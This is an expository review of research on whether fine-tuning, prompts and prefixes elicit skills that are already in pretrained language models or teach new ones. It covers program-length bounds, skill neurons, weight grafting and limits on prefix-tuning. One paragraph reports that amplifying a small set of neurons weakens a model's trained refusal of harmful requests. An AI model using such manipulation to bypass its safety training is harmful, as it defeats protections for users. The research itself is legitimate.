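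Anyone with the base model, the data and the training script can in principle rebuild the tuned weights, so the length of the data and script limits how much information tuning added. Here the limit is about a hundredth of a bit per parameter. The paper states that the one-bit results "understate" the added information, but its numbers imply that they overstate it. The same limit applies to a LoRA adapter of any size, so a large adapter trained on a small dataset holds no more information about the task than the dataset and training script do.

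To support their objection to the output-layer method of Chen and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied it to Olmo3-7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores on GSM8K. Other programs were shorter and scored higher.

Later work has found latent knowledge that needed changes well below the output layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. In one test, the models judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations identified the truth with perfect or near-perfect scores in every model, yet several base models answered poorly. Post-training corrected those answers, mostly through weights in the middle layers. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the hypothesis where it concerns the model's representation of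 the text, but not with the idea that post-training affects only the final stages of processing.

### The same tasks before pretraining and after post-training

To compare with starting from scratch, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their search on copies of the models with random weights. The best program for a random Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K, against 67.6% for the pretrained model. On IFEval, the random model scored 26.6% and the pretrained model 68.5%. A model can satisfy some IFEval rules, such as "do not use commas", without understanding the request, which helps explain the random model's score.

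The control measures what the search could find from random weights, which differs from the task's true complexity. A longer program could store the whole tuned model. At 16 bits each, its 7 billion weights take about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, and a program that replaced the random weights with these would also score 67.6%. The search did not test this program because it trained only on examples of the task. The control does show that 395,000 arithmetic examples could not make up for the missing pretraining.

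Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran the search on post-trained models. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Program length changed even more. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, while the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed 5 × 10⁶ bits for GSM8K and 2.5 × 10⁷ for IFEval. For the post-trained models, going beyond about 10⁴ bits made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes a high score reachable and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it, which fairly describes eliciting a latent skill.

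The 6.2-gigabyte figure is weak evidence, however. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, which take 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits at 16 bits each, so the figure appears to be the size of the entire model after full fine-tuning. By the argument used against BitDelta, a program closer to 3 × 10⁷ bits long could rebuild those weights from the training data, provided it repeats the run exactly. The measured drop for SmolLM3 after post-training is therefore probably exaggerated more than a thousandfold. This problem does not affect Olmo3-7B, whose drop was by a factor of 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval.

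The collapse may have another explanation. The post-training data for both models included material for GSM8K and IFEval, so the models may have already practised the skills that the short programs drew out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point this out and add two tasks to separate the effects, FLORES translation and e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and why. They plot curves for both tasks in an appendix but do not say in the text whether the collapse occurs there too.

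In most of the experiments, the "pretrained" model is the checkpoint from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 had trained on 8 trillion tokens by then, and it trained on another 3.2 trillion before post-training began. If the comparison uses the first-stage checkpoint, some of the credit given to post-training belongs to this extra training.

### What a short program can still teach

All the measured lengths are upper bounds. The finding that half a kilobyte is enough for 72.2% is safe, because a shorter program would only strengthen it. A claim that some score needs a long program is much less secure, because a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to beat their own curves with a hybrid program that fine-tuned the model on a few batches, kept the weight change from each batch separate, and then trained a multiplier for each change in each layer. The hybrid did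 not improve the curves, and they cannot tell whether the curves are close to the limit or the method was poor.

The information a model holds about a task is harder to estimate than the length of a program that uses the model to do the task. Estimating I(T_δ ; θ) requires showing that C(T_δ) is large, meaning that no short self-contained program does the task, and searching for programs can't show that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and base their version of the hypothesis on C(T_δ | θ), treating it as plausible that their tasks are complex without a model.

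That is a reasonable assumption for translation and word problems, but an impressive skill need not have a long description. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. So a fairly short program can produce superhuman chess, given enough computing time, and task complexity doesn't limit running time. In principle a short program could teach a language model something substantial by making it practise on problems that it sets and checks itself.

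*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) accounts for this missing work by measuring how much a system needs to reach a given score when its task input can be only slightly longer than the shortest description. Hidden computation is unlikely to explain Olmo3-32B's 72.2%, since the shortest programs mostly add a prompt and do no training.

A short program can also teach something short. Suppose someone invents a card game and puts the rules, 500 characters of English, into a prompt. A good model may then play legally, which it could not have done before. A program that did this without the model would be enormous, because it would need to understand English. Measured in bits, the model already had nearly everything it needed, yet the rules were new to it. The number of bits measures how much information was missing but not how much the task depended on it. GSM8K is a more favourable case for elicitation,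 because the missing information seems to be the form of a worked answer, and worked answers certainly appeared in the base models' training data.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), from a month earlier, similarly argues that accuracy, loss curves, sample size and standard description length do not cleanly separate fine-tuning that elicits existing skills from fine-tuning that must teach new ones. It proposes counting the bits of task-relevant information that training stores in the parameters. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both prompt examples and fine-tuning in bits, and divides each saving into bits stored and bits used.

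Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, test whether the base model can already produce a behaviour given enough attempts, rather than counting bits. If it can, training that makes the behaviour common is elicitation, whereas training that first makes a behaviour possible creates a capability.

Their argument relies on a standard result about reinforcement learning that keeps the tuned model close to the base model. If p₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of answer y to input x, R is the reward, and β sets the strength of the pull towards the base model, the best tuned probabilities are

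q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities the model already assigns to its answers. Suppose the model gives a correct answer with probability 0.001 and a common wrong one with probability 0.3, the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and β = 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises them from 1 to 300 to about 73 to 1. On a benchmark that would look like a new skill, though the model could have found the answer in a few thousand attempts before training.

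Li and Liu's test and the count of bits lead to different conclusions about the card game. Without the rules, the base model would be very unlikely to play a legal game in a reasonable number of attempts, so by their test the prompt added something new. But the test's result depends on how many attempts the examiner allows and how the model samples its answers. Li and Liu call the test a diagnostic concept with no single way to measure it, and they report no experiments.

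For safety, the length of the program may matter more than whether it teaches or elicits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to the release of model weights. If I(T_δ ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, publishing the weights does not make the task easier. An evaluator can't measure I(T_δ ; θ), for the reasons above, but can look for short programs that bring out the dangerous behaviour. A program of a few kilobytes would be a clear warning, because almost anyone could store and share it. If the search finds no short program, that is only weak reassurance, since the search gives an upper bound on the length and a shorter program may exist.

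## Skill neurons found by prompt tuning

The length of a program shows how little a base model needs to perform a task, but not which parts of the model perform it. To find those parts, Wang and colleagues trained soft prompts for RoBERTa-base, a smaller RoBERTa with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, while keeping the model frozen. They then searched the model for skill neurons, whose activity predicts the right answer.

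### How the search works

Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which takes the vector x at one position in the text and computes

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

K and V are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of f(xKᵀ + b₁) is the activation of one neuron, and it sets how much of that neuron's fixed vector goes into the output. RoBERTa-base has 3,072 neurons in each layer, or 36,864 in all.

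The soft prompt consists of 127 trained vectors placed before the sentence. Every position in RoBERTa can attend to every other, so a neuron's activation at a prompt position depends on the sentence that follows. Wang and colleagues measured activations only at the prompt positions.

Take a task with two labels, favourable (1) and unfavourable (0). Let a(N, p, x) be the activation of neuron N at prompt position p when the input sentence is x. The first step is to compute a baseline:

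baseline(N, p) = average of a(N, p, x) over the training sentences

On a separate set of development sentences, an activation above the baseline counts as a prediction of 1, and any other activation as a prediction of 0. Acc(N, p) is the share of these predictions that are right. A neuron that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, so the score takes the larger of the two:

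Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

Wang and colleagues trained five prompts, P₁ to P₅, from different random starting points. They kept each neuron's best position in each prompt and averaged:

Pred(N) = (1/5) · Σₖ max { Pred(N, p) : p in Pₖ }

Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 0.4 at some position, and an activation above the baseline counts as a prediction that the sentence is favourable. Its activations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 on five favourable sentences, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 on five unfavourable ones. It classifies four of each group correctly, so its accuracy and its score are both 0.8. Another neuron rises above its baseline for one of the favourable sentences and all five unfavourable ones. Its accuracy is only 0.1, but reversing its predictions would make 90% of them correct, so it scores 0.9 and is the better indicator. If the first neuron's best positions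 in the five prompts score 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, its final score is their average, 0.8.

Some tasks have three labels. In MNLI, for example, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Wang and colleagues split such a task into two yes-or-no questions, took the best neuron for each question, and fitted a small classifier to the two activations.

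### One neuron against the whole model

The table gives accuracy in per cent on all seven tasks. SST-2 and IMDB use film reviews, the Tweet task is to classify the sentiment of tweets, and the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The AG News task is to separate business from sport, and the DBpedia task is to separate companies from athletes.

| Task | Guessing | Top neurons, random model | Top neurons, random prompt | Top neurons, tuned prompt | Full model, tuned prompt |
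|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

On SST-2, a single neuron does as well as the whole model with its trained prompt, and on MNLI, two neurons come within about two points of it. Neurons don't match the model this closely on Tweet. The method picks and scores neurons on the same development sentences, which inflates the results a little. The effect should be small on SST-2, which has 13,470 such sentences.

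In Wang and colleagues' noise experiment, disturbing the most predictive neurons first reduced accuracy on all seven tasks far more than disturbing neurons in random order. On Tweet, disturbing the neurons that best predicted SST-2 or IMDB labels also reduced accuracy far more than disturbing those for unrelated tasks. These neurons therefore seem to be used for sentiment tasks in general.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the neurons merely prepare the model to output a particular label word. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words and repeated the search, and the ranking of neurons hardly changed (the average rank correlation was 0.87). Their check on whether the neurons simply respond to emotive words is less convincing. They listed the words most and least associated with the top SST-2 neuron and judged that none conveyed sentiment, but the words at the bottom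 of one list include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which are usually criticisms in film reviews.

### Whether the skill came before the tuning

Prompt tuning changes no weights, so the neurons predate it. A study must still show that they responded to sentiment, or to whatever else the task requires, before anyone trained the prompt.

The random-prompt column is the main evidence. With 127 untrained random vectors in front of the sentence, the best neuron predicted SST-2 labels with 78.1% accuracy. The best neuron in a network with random weights reached only 52.8%, so lucky selection from thousands of neurons explains very little of the result. With an ordinary written prompt, accuracy was 83.3%.

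The labels are used here only to choose a neuron, a position and a direction. There are about 4.7 million combinations of neuron and position, each with two possible directions, so the choice carries roughly 23 bits of information about the task. If 23 bits are enough to classify 78% of reviews correctly, RoBERTa must already have separated positive reviews from negative ones fairly well.

The evidence from this comparison is much weaker on some other tasks. On the two topic tasks, random prompts do nearly as well as trained prompts. On SST-2 they close about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the random model and the trained prompt. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they close less than a fifth of it, and on Tweet none. (The random model's 48.3% on Tweet didn't vary over five runs, so it is probably the share of the most common label.) Wang and colleagues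 conclude that skill neurons are most likely generated in pretraining, but this experiment gives little support for that on MNLI.

One possible explanation for the 13.5-point gap between 78.1% and 91.6% on SST-2 is that training the prompt changes what the earlier layers send to the prompt positions. With a random prompt, those positions collect an arbitrary mixture of information about the sentence, and training would make them collect its sentiment. The neuron would then receive a cleaner version of a signal that the model already computed, which is elicitation. But the prompt has 127 × 768 = 97,536 numbers and was trained on nearly 54,000 labelled sentences, so it could also hold new information. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also searches for the best neuron separately under each kind of prompt, so the two accuracies may come from different neurons.

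Wang and colleagues also tested adapters and BitFit, which adapt the model in other ways but likewise leave the neurons' weights unchanged. They tuned RoBERTa with each method and then perturbed the neurons they had found with soft prompts. Accuracy again dropped sharply, most of all when the neurons came from similar tasks. This rules out the idea that skill neurons are a by-product of soft prompts. It is weaker evidence that the complete skill existed before tuning, because all these methods work through the same frozen neurons and might well rely on the same useful features even if each had to assemble the skill anew.

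### A predictive neuron is not a whole skill

A neuron that separates good reviews from bad ones with 91.6% accuracy depends on the processing done by the attention steps and lower layers. In a pruning experiment, Wang and colleagues let only the top 2% of skill neurons vary in the upper nine layers and fixed the rest at their baselines. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. So a small share of the upper neurons accounts for most of the task-specific processing, but the experiment left the lower three layers and all the attention steps intact.

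*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (Ackermann and Ohmer, 2023) repeated the search on RoBERTa-base, extended it to T5-base, and found skill neurons in both. Zeroing the most predictive 1% to 15% of neurons reduced accuracy much more than zeroing random ones.

Ackermann and Ohmer then tested the prompts on adversarial examples, which have small changes, such as typos or synonyms, meant to fool a model without altering the meaning. RoBERTa's accuracy on QNLI fell from 90.4% to 45.1%, and T5's fell from 92.4% to 60.1%. On these examples, almost every neuron predicted the labels better than the model did. The scoring rule explains part of that, since Pred can't fall below 50% and the models' accuracy did, but they saw the same with plain accuracy. The network contained information that the model's output did not reflect. All these neurons would have counted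 as skill neurons if prediction were the only criterion.

In T5, the neurons that were most predictive on ordinary data tended to remain so on the adversarial data, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.84. In RoBERTa, the correlations were about zero. Zeroing the skill neurons found on ordinary data also lowered T5's adversarial accuracy more than zeroing random neurons did, but this was not true of RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model withstands such attacks better if it keeps using its skill neurons.

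That is plausible, but it rests on two models, and T5's advantage could instead come from the attacks having been developed against BERT and RoBERTa. The advantage is also smaller than it looks. T5 scored 59.2% on the altered paraphrase questions, where 59% of the examples share one label, and both models scored about 45% on the altered SST-2. T5 clearly beat chance only on QNLI.

### The same skill as a few thousand changed weights

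Wang and colleagues looked for a skill in the activations of a frozen model, whereas Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for it in the weights that training changes. Panigrahi and colleagues objected that a neuron's activation depends on the input and many other weights, so it doesn't locate a skill in particular parameters.

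They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks, with only the layer that turns tokens into vectors held fixed. Then they copied a few of the new weights back into the base model, an operation they call grafting:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

The mask γ has a 0 or 1 for every weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a 1 selects the fine-tuned value and a 0 keeps the original one. To find a good mask, Panigrahi and colleagues began with the weights that had moved furthest in training, then adjusted the selection over 100 optimisation steps to keep the task error low. The weights that moved furthest did much worse without this optimisation.

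Grafting at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights (fewer than 8,500 numbers) onto the pretrained model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On SST-2, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fully tuned model 92.3%. On QNLI, they scored 84.7% and 88.0%. Storing 8,500 numbers at 16 bits each takes 17 kilobytes, and storing their positions takes about the same amount again.

Panigrahi and colleagues describe these skills as newly learnt, but their control suggests that the grafted weights hold only a small part of what the skill needs. When they set all the weights outside the region to zero, the model failed even when the region covered 90% of the network. The few thousand grafted weights work only in combination with the rest of the pretrained weights.

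The amount of training data affected some tasks more than others, as random prompts did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With 64-shot training sets (a shot is one labelled example, usually counted per label), fine-tuning reached 90.5% on SST-2, a sentiment task, and 67.5% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. With 4,096-shot sets it reached 92.3% and 81.8%, a gain of about 2 points on SST-2 and 14 on MNLI.

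Whether a skill could be localised also depended on how the model was trained. The results above all used SGD, a basic optimiser. When Panigrahi and colleagues switched to AdamW, which is more common and reached similar accuracy, they found no small region that worked on single tasks. They could find one again after adding a penalty on the total movement of the weights. So a skill's compact location is partly a product of the optimiser, and a fine-tuned skill that is hard to localise may be no deeper than one that is easy to localise.

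Similarly, grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model works poorly, although BitFit, which trains only the biases, gets almost the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. A soft prompt, the biases or a small set of scattered ordinary weights can therefore each produce roughly the same performance. If such different small changes all work, most of the skill probably lies in the base model they share. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) supports this view, reporting that fine-tuning the modules associated with a skill gave no clear accuracy advantage over fine-tuning the same number of random modules.

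### Tests on newer and larger models

Wang and colleagues tested only English classification tasks on RoBERTa-base, which is small by current standards. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an instruction-tuned Qwen 1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters. Each position in this model can use only the text before it, so they placed the soft prompt after the request. They looked for neurons whose activations at the prompt correlate with a chosen numeric measure of each example, such as the size of the model's error.

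In multiple-choice arithmetic, this turned up a neuron whose lowest activations came from multiplication questions that can be answered by checking only the last digit. The neuron responds to questions that allow this shortcut, though someone who knew only that it tracked success might have called it a multiplication neuron. Zhao and colleagues report only correlations and leave open whether the neuron influences the answers.

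In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a separate group, did intervene on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their method ranks neurons by how consistently they push in the same direction as the rest of their layer's update on code or mathematics problems, and can drop those that also rank highly on other kinds of problems. Suppressing the selected neurons damaged the target ability more than other abilities. This extends the disturbance test to far harder skills, but the models were already post-trained, so it can't show that the skills came from pretraining. The evidence for reasoning is patchier. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to locate neurons succeeded for language but had mixed results for reasoning.

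In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that predict whether a model is inventing an answer, and where those neurons originate. They had six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, answer trivia questions ten times each, and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier on very few neurons to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was correct 82.7% of the time, against 68.4% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons.

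Gao and colleagues then applied the classifiers, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers beat guessing on all six models and all three sets of questions, so the signal was there before post-training. Post-training also changed these neurons' weights less than those of most neurons, but the size of this effect varies between models. On a scale where 1 marks the least changed neuron and 0.5 the average, Mistral-Small's neurons scored 0.97, while the paper gives only a lower bound of 0.58 for the Gemma and Llama models.

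Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked this on two models with 4 billion parameters. The prediction held up, but 19 of the 22 neurons that the method chose in one model each had activity that correlated above 0.7 with that of at least one other neuron. Refitting the classifier on resampled data often selected different neurons. Suppressing nine of the chosen neurons cut trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers cut it to 48.2%, a difference of about one point. A list of skill neurons is best read as a sample from a larger group that carries the same information.

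Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the neurons they had identified by factors from 0 to 3, without any training. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises and comply with harmful requests, though not steadily in every model. Post-training had made these models decline such requests, and scaling fewer than one neuron in a thousand weakened that tendency.

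## Soft prompts and prefixes on tasks the model never learned

Wang and colleagues' soft prompts worked through neurons RoBERTa already had, on tasks its pretraining text had probably covered in some form. A harder test is to train a prompt for a task that pretraining certainly left out. Petrov, Torr and Bibi ran this test on transformers small enough to pretrain from scratch in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), and they gave a mathematical reason to expect failure. They studied prefix-tuning because, in a model that reads from left to right, a prefix can do anything a soft prompt placed before the text can do, and a soft prompt can do anything written words can. A limit on prefixes therefore applies to all three.

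### One attention head

Attention lets each position in a text collect information from other positions. A transformer layer has several attention heads, and each head scores pairs of positions, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. If xᵢ is the vector at position i, and H and V are frozen matrices, then

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ H xⱼ

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σᵣ exp(score(i, r))

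tᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) · V xⱼ

Now put one trained vector s in front of the text. It adds the term exp(xᵢᵀ H s) to the sum in the denominator and leaves every numerator as it was. Let αᵢ be the share of attention that position i now gives to the prefix. The text tokens divide the remaining 1 − αᵢ in the same proportions as before:

A′(i, j) = (1 − αᵢ) · A(i, j)

t′ᵢ = αᵢ · V s + (1 − αᵢ) · tᵢ

If the head gave one token twice as much attention as another before the prefix s was added, it still does, whatever s is. Training s can only change how much attention the prefix takes and which fixed vector, V s, it adds to the output. Full fine-tuning can change H, and therefore the ratio of attention between the tokens.

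Suppose a head attends to three tokens for which exp(score) is 6, 3 and 1. Their attention shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their V x vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the output is (7, 4). Now add a prefix for which exp(score) is 10 and V s is (0, 20). The sum rises from 10 to 20, so the prefix gets half the attention and the tokens' shares fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The new output is half of (0, 20) plus half of (7, 4), which is (3.5, 12).

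Suppose a new task needs the opposite order, with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which would give (7, 9). A prefix that takes half the attention and has V s = (7, 14) produces exactly (7, 9), so the limit doesn't prevent the right output for a single input. But the same prefix has to work for every input. If another text has the same scores and a third token whose V x is (0, 0), the right output is (1, 3), but the prefix produces (6.5, 8.5). The task needs a correction that depends on the text, and the prefix adds nearly the same one each time.

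A longer prefix adds a mixture of several fixed vectors, and the mixture can vary with the token attending to it. But Petrov and colleagues found that in trained prefixes, attention spreads over the prefix positions in nearly the same proportions whatever the input, so the mixture hardly varies. They suspect that this is because each prefix vector has two competing jobs, drawing attention through H and setting the direction of the change through V. They also checked the first layer of Meta's LLaMA, where a prefix left the relative attention over the text unchanged, as the formula predicts.

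### When layers are stacked

The formula is exact only where the prefix has not already altered the layer's input. A second layer reads the outputs t′ of the first. Petrov and colleagues worked out its scores for a simplified case with nothing between the two attention layers. With μ = V s from the first layer and H₂ as the second layer's matrix,

score₂(i, j) = αᵢαⱼ · μᵀH₂μ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) · tᵢᵀH₂μ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) · μᵀH₂tⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) · tᵢᵀH₂tⱼ

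The third term varies with the token being read, so a prefix in the first layer can change the relative attention in the second. It might, for example, make every position attend more to numbers. Only the last term compares the contents of the two tokens, and it uses the frozen matrix H₂. If no head already matches a number with its duplicates, the prefix cannot directly add that comparison.

For a deep network with feed-forward layers between the attention layers, this argument is no longer a proof. Petrov and colleagues argue that prefix-tuning would still learn inefficiently, because each token interacts with a trained vector only through one number, the attention it gives to that vector, while frozen weights do all the mixing between tokens. The only case where they are certain it fails is a feed-forward layer with all-zero weights, which destroys the input so that no prefix can restore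 it. Pretraining is unlikely to produce such a layer, so whether the limit matters in deep models is mostly a question for experiments.

### Sorting, adding and counting

The first experiment used a transformer with one layer and one head. Petrov and colleagues pretrained it on sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order, until it got the whole ordering right 91% of the time. They then tuned it to sort in descending order. The pretrained head attends to the smallest digits first, but descending order requires attending to the largest first.

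For the other experiments they pretrained models on four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so an untuned model got each one right about a quarter of the time. They then tuned for these four tasks and for two that were not in the pretraining sequences. One was to sort in ascending order and then add one. The other, the double histogram, replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 1, 3, 5 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1.

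| Pretrained model | Target | Update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort only, 1 layer, 1 head | Descending sort | Full fine-tuning | 85% |
| Ascending sort only, 1 layer, 1 head | Descending sort | Prefix, 1 vector | 0% |
| Four tasks, 1 layer, 4 heads | Each of the four tasks | Prefix | 90–98% |
| Four tasks, 40 layers, 4 heads | Sort, then add one | Prefix, 10 vectors | 93% |
| Four tasks, 40 layers, 4 heads | Double histogram | Prefix, 10 vectors | 1% |
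| Four tasks, 4 layers, 4 heads | Double histogram | Prefix, 12 vectors | 0% |
| Four tasks, 4 layers, 4 heads | Double histogram | Rank-1 LoRA, feed-forward layers only | 92% |

A prefix could get the model to perform any of the four pretrained tasks and to combine two of them, but it could not get the model to perform the counting task. That task isn't intrinsically hard, since a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly.

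Petrov and colleagues also looked at how the selection works. In the one-layer model, some heads had learned to read the digits from smallest to largest and others from largest to smallest. Without a prefix, the attention layer's output at the last input digit was unrelated to the task the model then performed. With a prefix, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task. They think the layer works on all four tasks in parallel, and that the vector added by the prefix marks the answer that the feed-forward layer should pass on. Under the formula, a prefix could also effectively silence a single head by taking nearly all of its attention, because each head has its own H.

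The descending-sort result is a lopsided comparison between one trained vector and every weight in the model. The LoRA result is much fairer because the adapter and the 12-vector prefix have the same number of parameters. But it also complicates the explanation, because the adapter learned to count without changing the attention matrices. The task therefore required trained parameters that change the input to later attention layers, but not new attention matrices. In a rank-1 update, one trained vector measures the token and another sets the direction of the change, whereas a single prefix vector has to do both through frozen matrices. This difference may matter more than any rule about attention patterns.

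The 0% shows that training found no working prefix, but one might still exist, because no proof covers a four-layer model. Petrov and colleagues say that they mostly used toy problems and leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. They suggest using prefix-tuning as a diagnostic, reasoning that if it fails, the model probably lacks a necessary skill. They also predict, but did not test, that no number of example pairs in its prompt would teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen.

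### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach similar limits without looking inside the network. They start from what pretraining rewards. If each training sequence comes from one of many tasks τ and nothing names the task, the best possible predictor averages over the tasks, weighting each by its probability given the text so far:

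P(next | text) = Σ_τ P(next | text, τ) · P(τ | text)

P(τ | text) ∝ P(text | τ) · P(τ)

A large enough network, trained long enough on such data, should behave almost like this Bayesian mixture. A prompt then works as evidence that shifts weight towards the tasks that would probably have produced it, but it doesn't change any task's predictor.

Suppose the pretraining tasks are three equally common coins that land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After a prompt of three tails, the weights on the coins are about 0.79, 0.19 and 0.01, and the predicted chance of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.27. With a longer run of mostly tails, the prediction gets arbitrarily close to 0.2. Genewein and colleagues show more generally that if the target is a single task with nonzero probability in pretraining, a long enough prompt makes the mixture's predictions nearly optimal for that task.

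They identify two kinds of target for which prompting may not work. One is a mixture with several modes, such as a source that picks the 0.2 coin or the 0.8 coin with equal probability for each sequence. The ideal starting state gives each of those coins a weight of one half and the fair coin none. No sequence of flips produces that state from the three-coin mixture, because the 0.2 and 0.8 coins have equal weight only when there are as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail raises the fair coin's weight. After one such pair, the weights are about 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28.

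The other kind is a wholly new atomic task, one that needs behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the mixture. Its prior weight P(τ) is zero, so its weight stays at zero whatever the evidence. A coin bias that never came up in pretraining doesn't count as new if pretraining drew biases from the whole range. Genewein and colleagues admit that it may be hard to say what counts as new for the largest models, whose training tasks are known only implicitly. For example, the invented card game from earlier has new rules, but a model that has learned to follow written rules may treat the game as another case of that task.

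Their experiments used coin flips because the ideal prediction can be calculated exactly. They pretrained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on sequences of 100 flips from coins with uniformly distributed biases. They then tuned each model on sequences of 50 flips from a target source and measured its cumulative regret, which is how much its total prediction error exceeds that of a predictor that knows which coin is in use.

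For a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt of six vectors produced ideal predictions in both networks, which even the best of all 64 possible prompts of six real flips did not. For the mixture of a 0.2 coin and a 0.8 coin, the soft prompt improved the predictions but fell short of the ideal, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached the ideal, as did a rank-4 LoRA on the transformer's attention layer, and their predictions stayed good beyond the 50 flips used in tuning.

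So the limit on mixtures held in practice for soft prompts, although the theory strictly covers only prompts made of real tokens. None of these experiments tested a wholly new task. For the limit on new tasks, Genewein and colleagues cite Petrov and colleagues, using the later, softer wording of their claim. The abstract of the first version of Petrov and colleagues' paper said that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", and the later one says they "may not be able to".

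Another result from Genewein and colleagues fits the Bayesian account badly. They trained soft prompts for transformers with random, untrained weights, which have no pretraining tasks to select from. With these prompts, the transformers' predictions were close to ideal on both the two-coin mixture and the uniformly random coins, though they got worse quickly after 50 flips. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM. A soft prompt can therefore do more than choose among learned tasks, at least in a transformer and for problems this simple.

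### Proofs that a prompt can do anything

Several mathematical results seem to contradict these limits. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given*, a 2025 conference paper, goes further and proves that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt, if it may write intermediate steps.

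The conflict is smaller than it looks. The attention formula fixes how text tokens share attention among themselves, but a very long prefix can determine the output without relying on that attention. Each text token attends to whichever prefix vectors match it and picks up the values stored there, so the prefix acts as a lookup table. In a small version of this from an earlier paper, Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which one trained vector determines the answer to every possible one-token input. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion such mappings, and a single written token could select only ten of them. The vector lists the answers, and as they remark, someone who already had that list would not need a learning algorithm.

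Most of these proofs also rely on specially chosen model weights. They show that there is some transformer that prompts can steer to any function. A practitioner has a particular model, whose weights came from predicting text, and wants to know whether training will find a prompt for a particular task. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that prompts can steer to any of a broad class of functions. It also proves that, for a single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, some datasets of just two examples can't be reproduced with any prompt, whatever its length.

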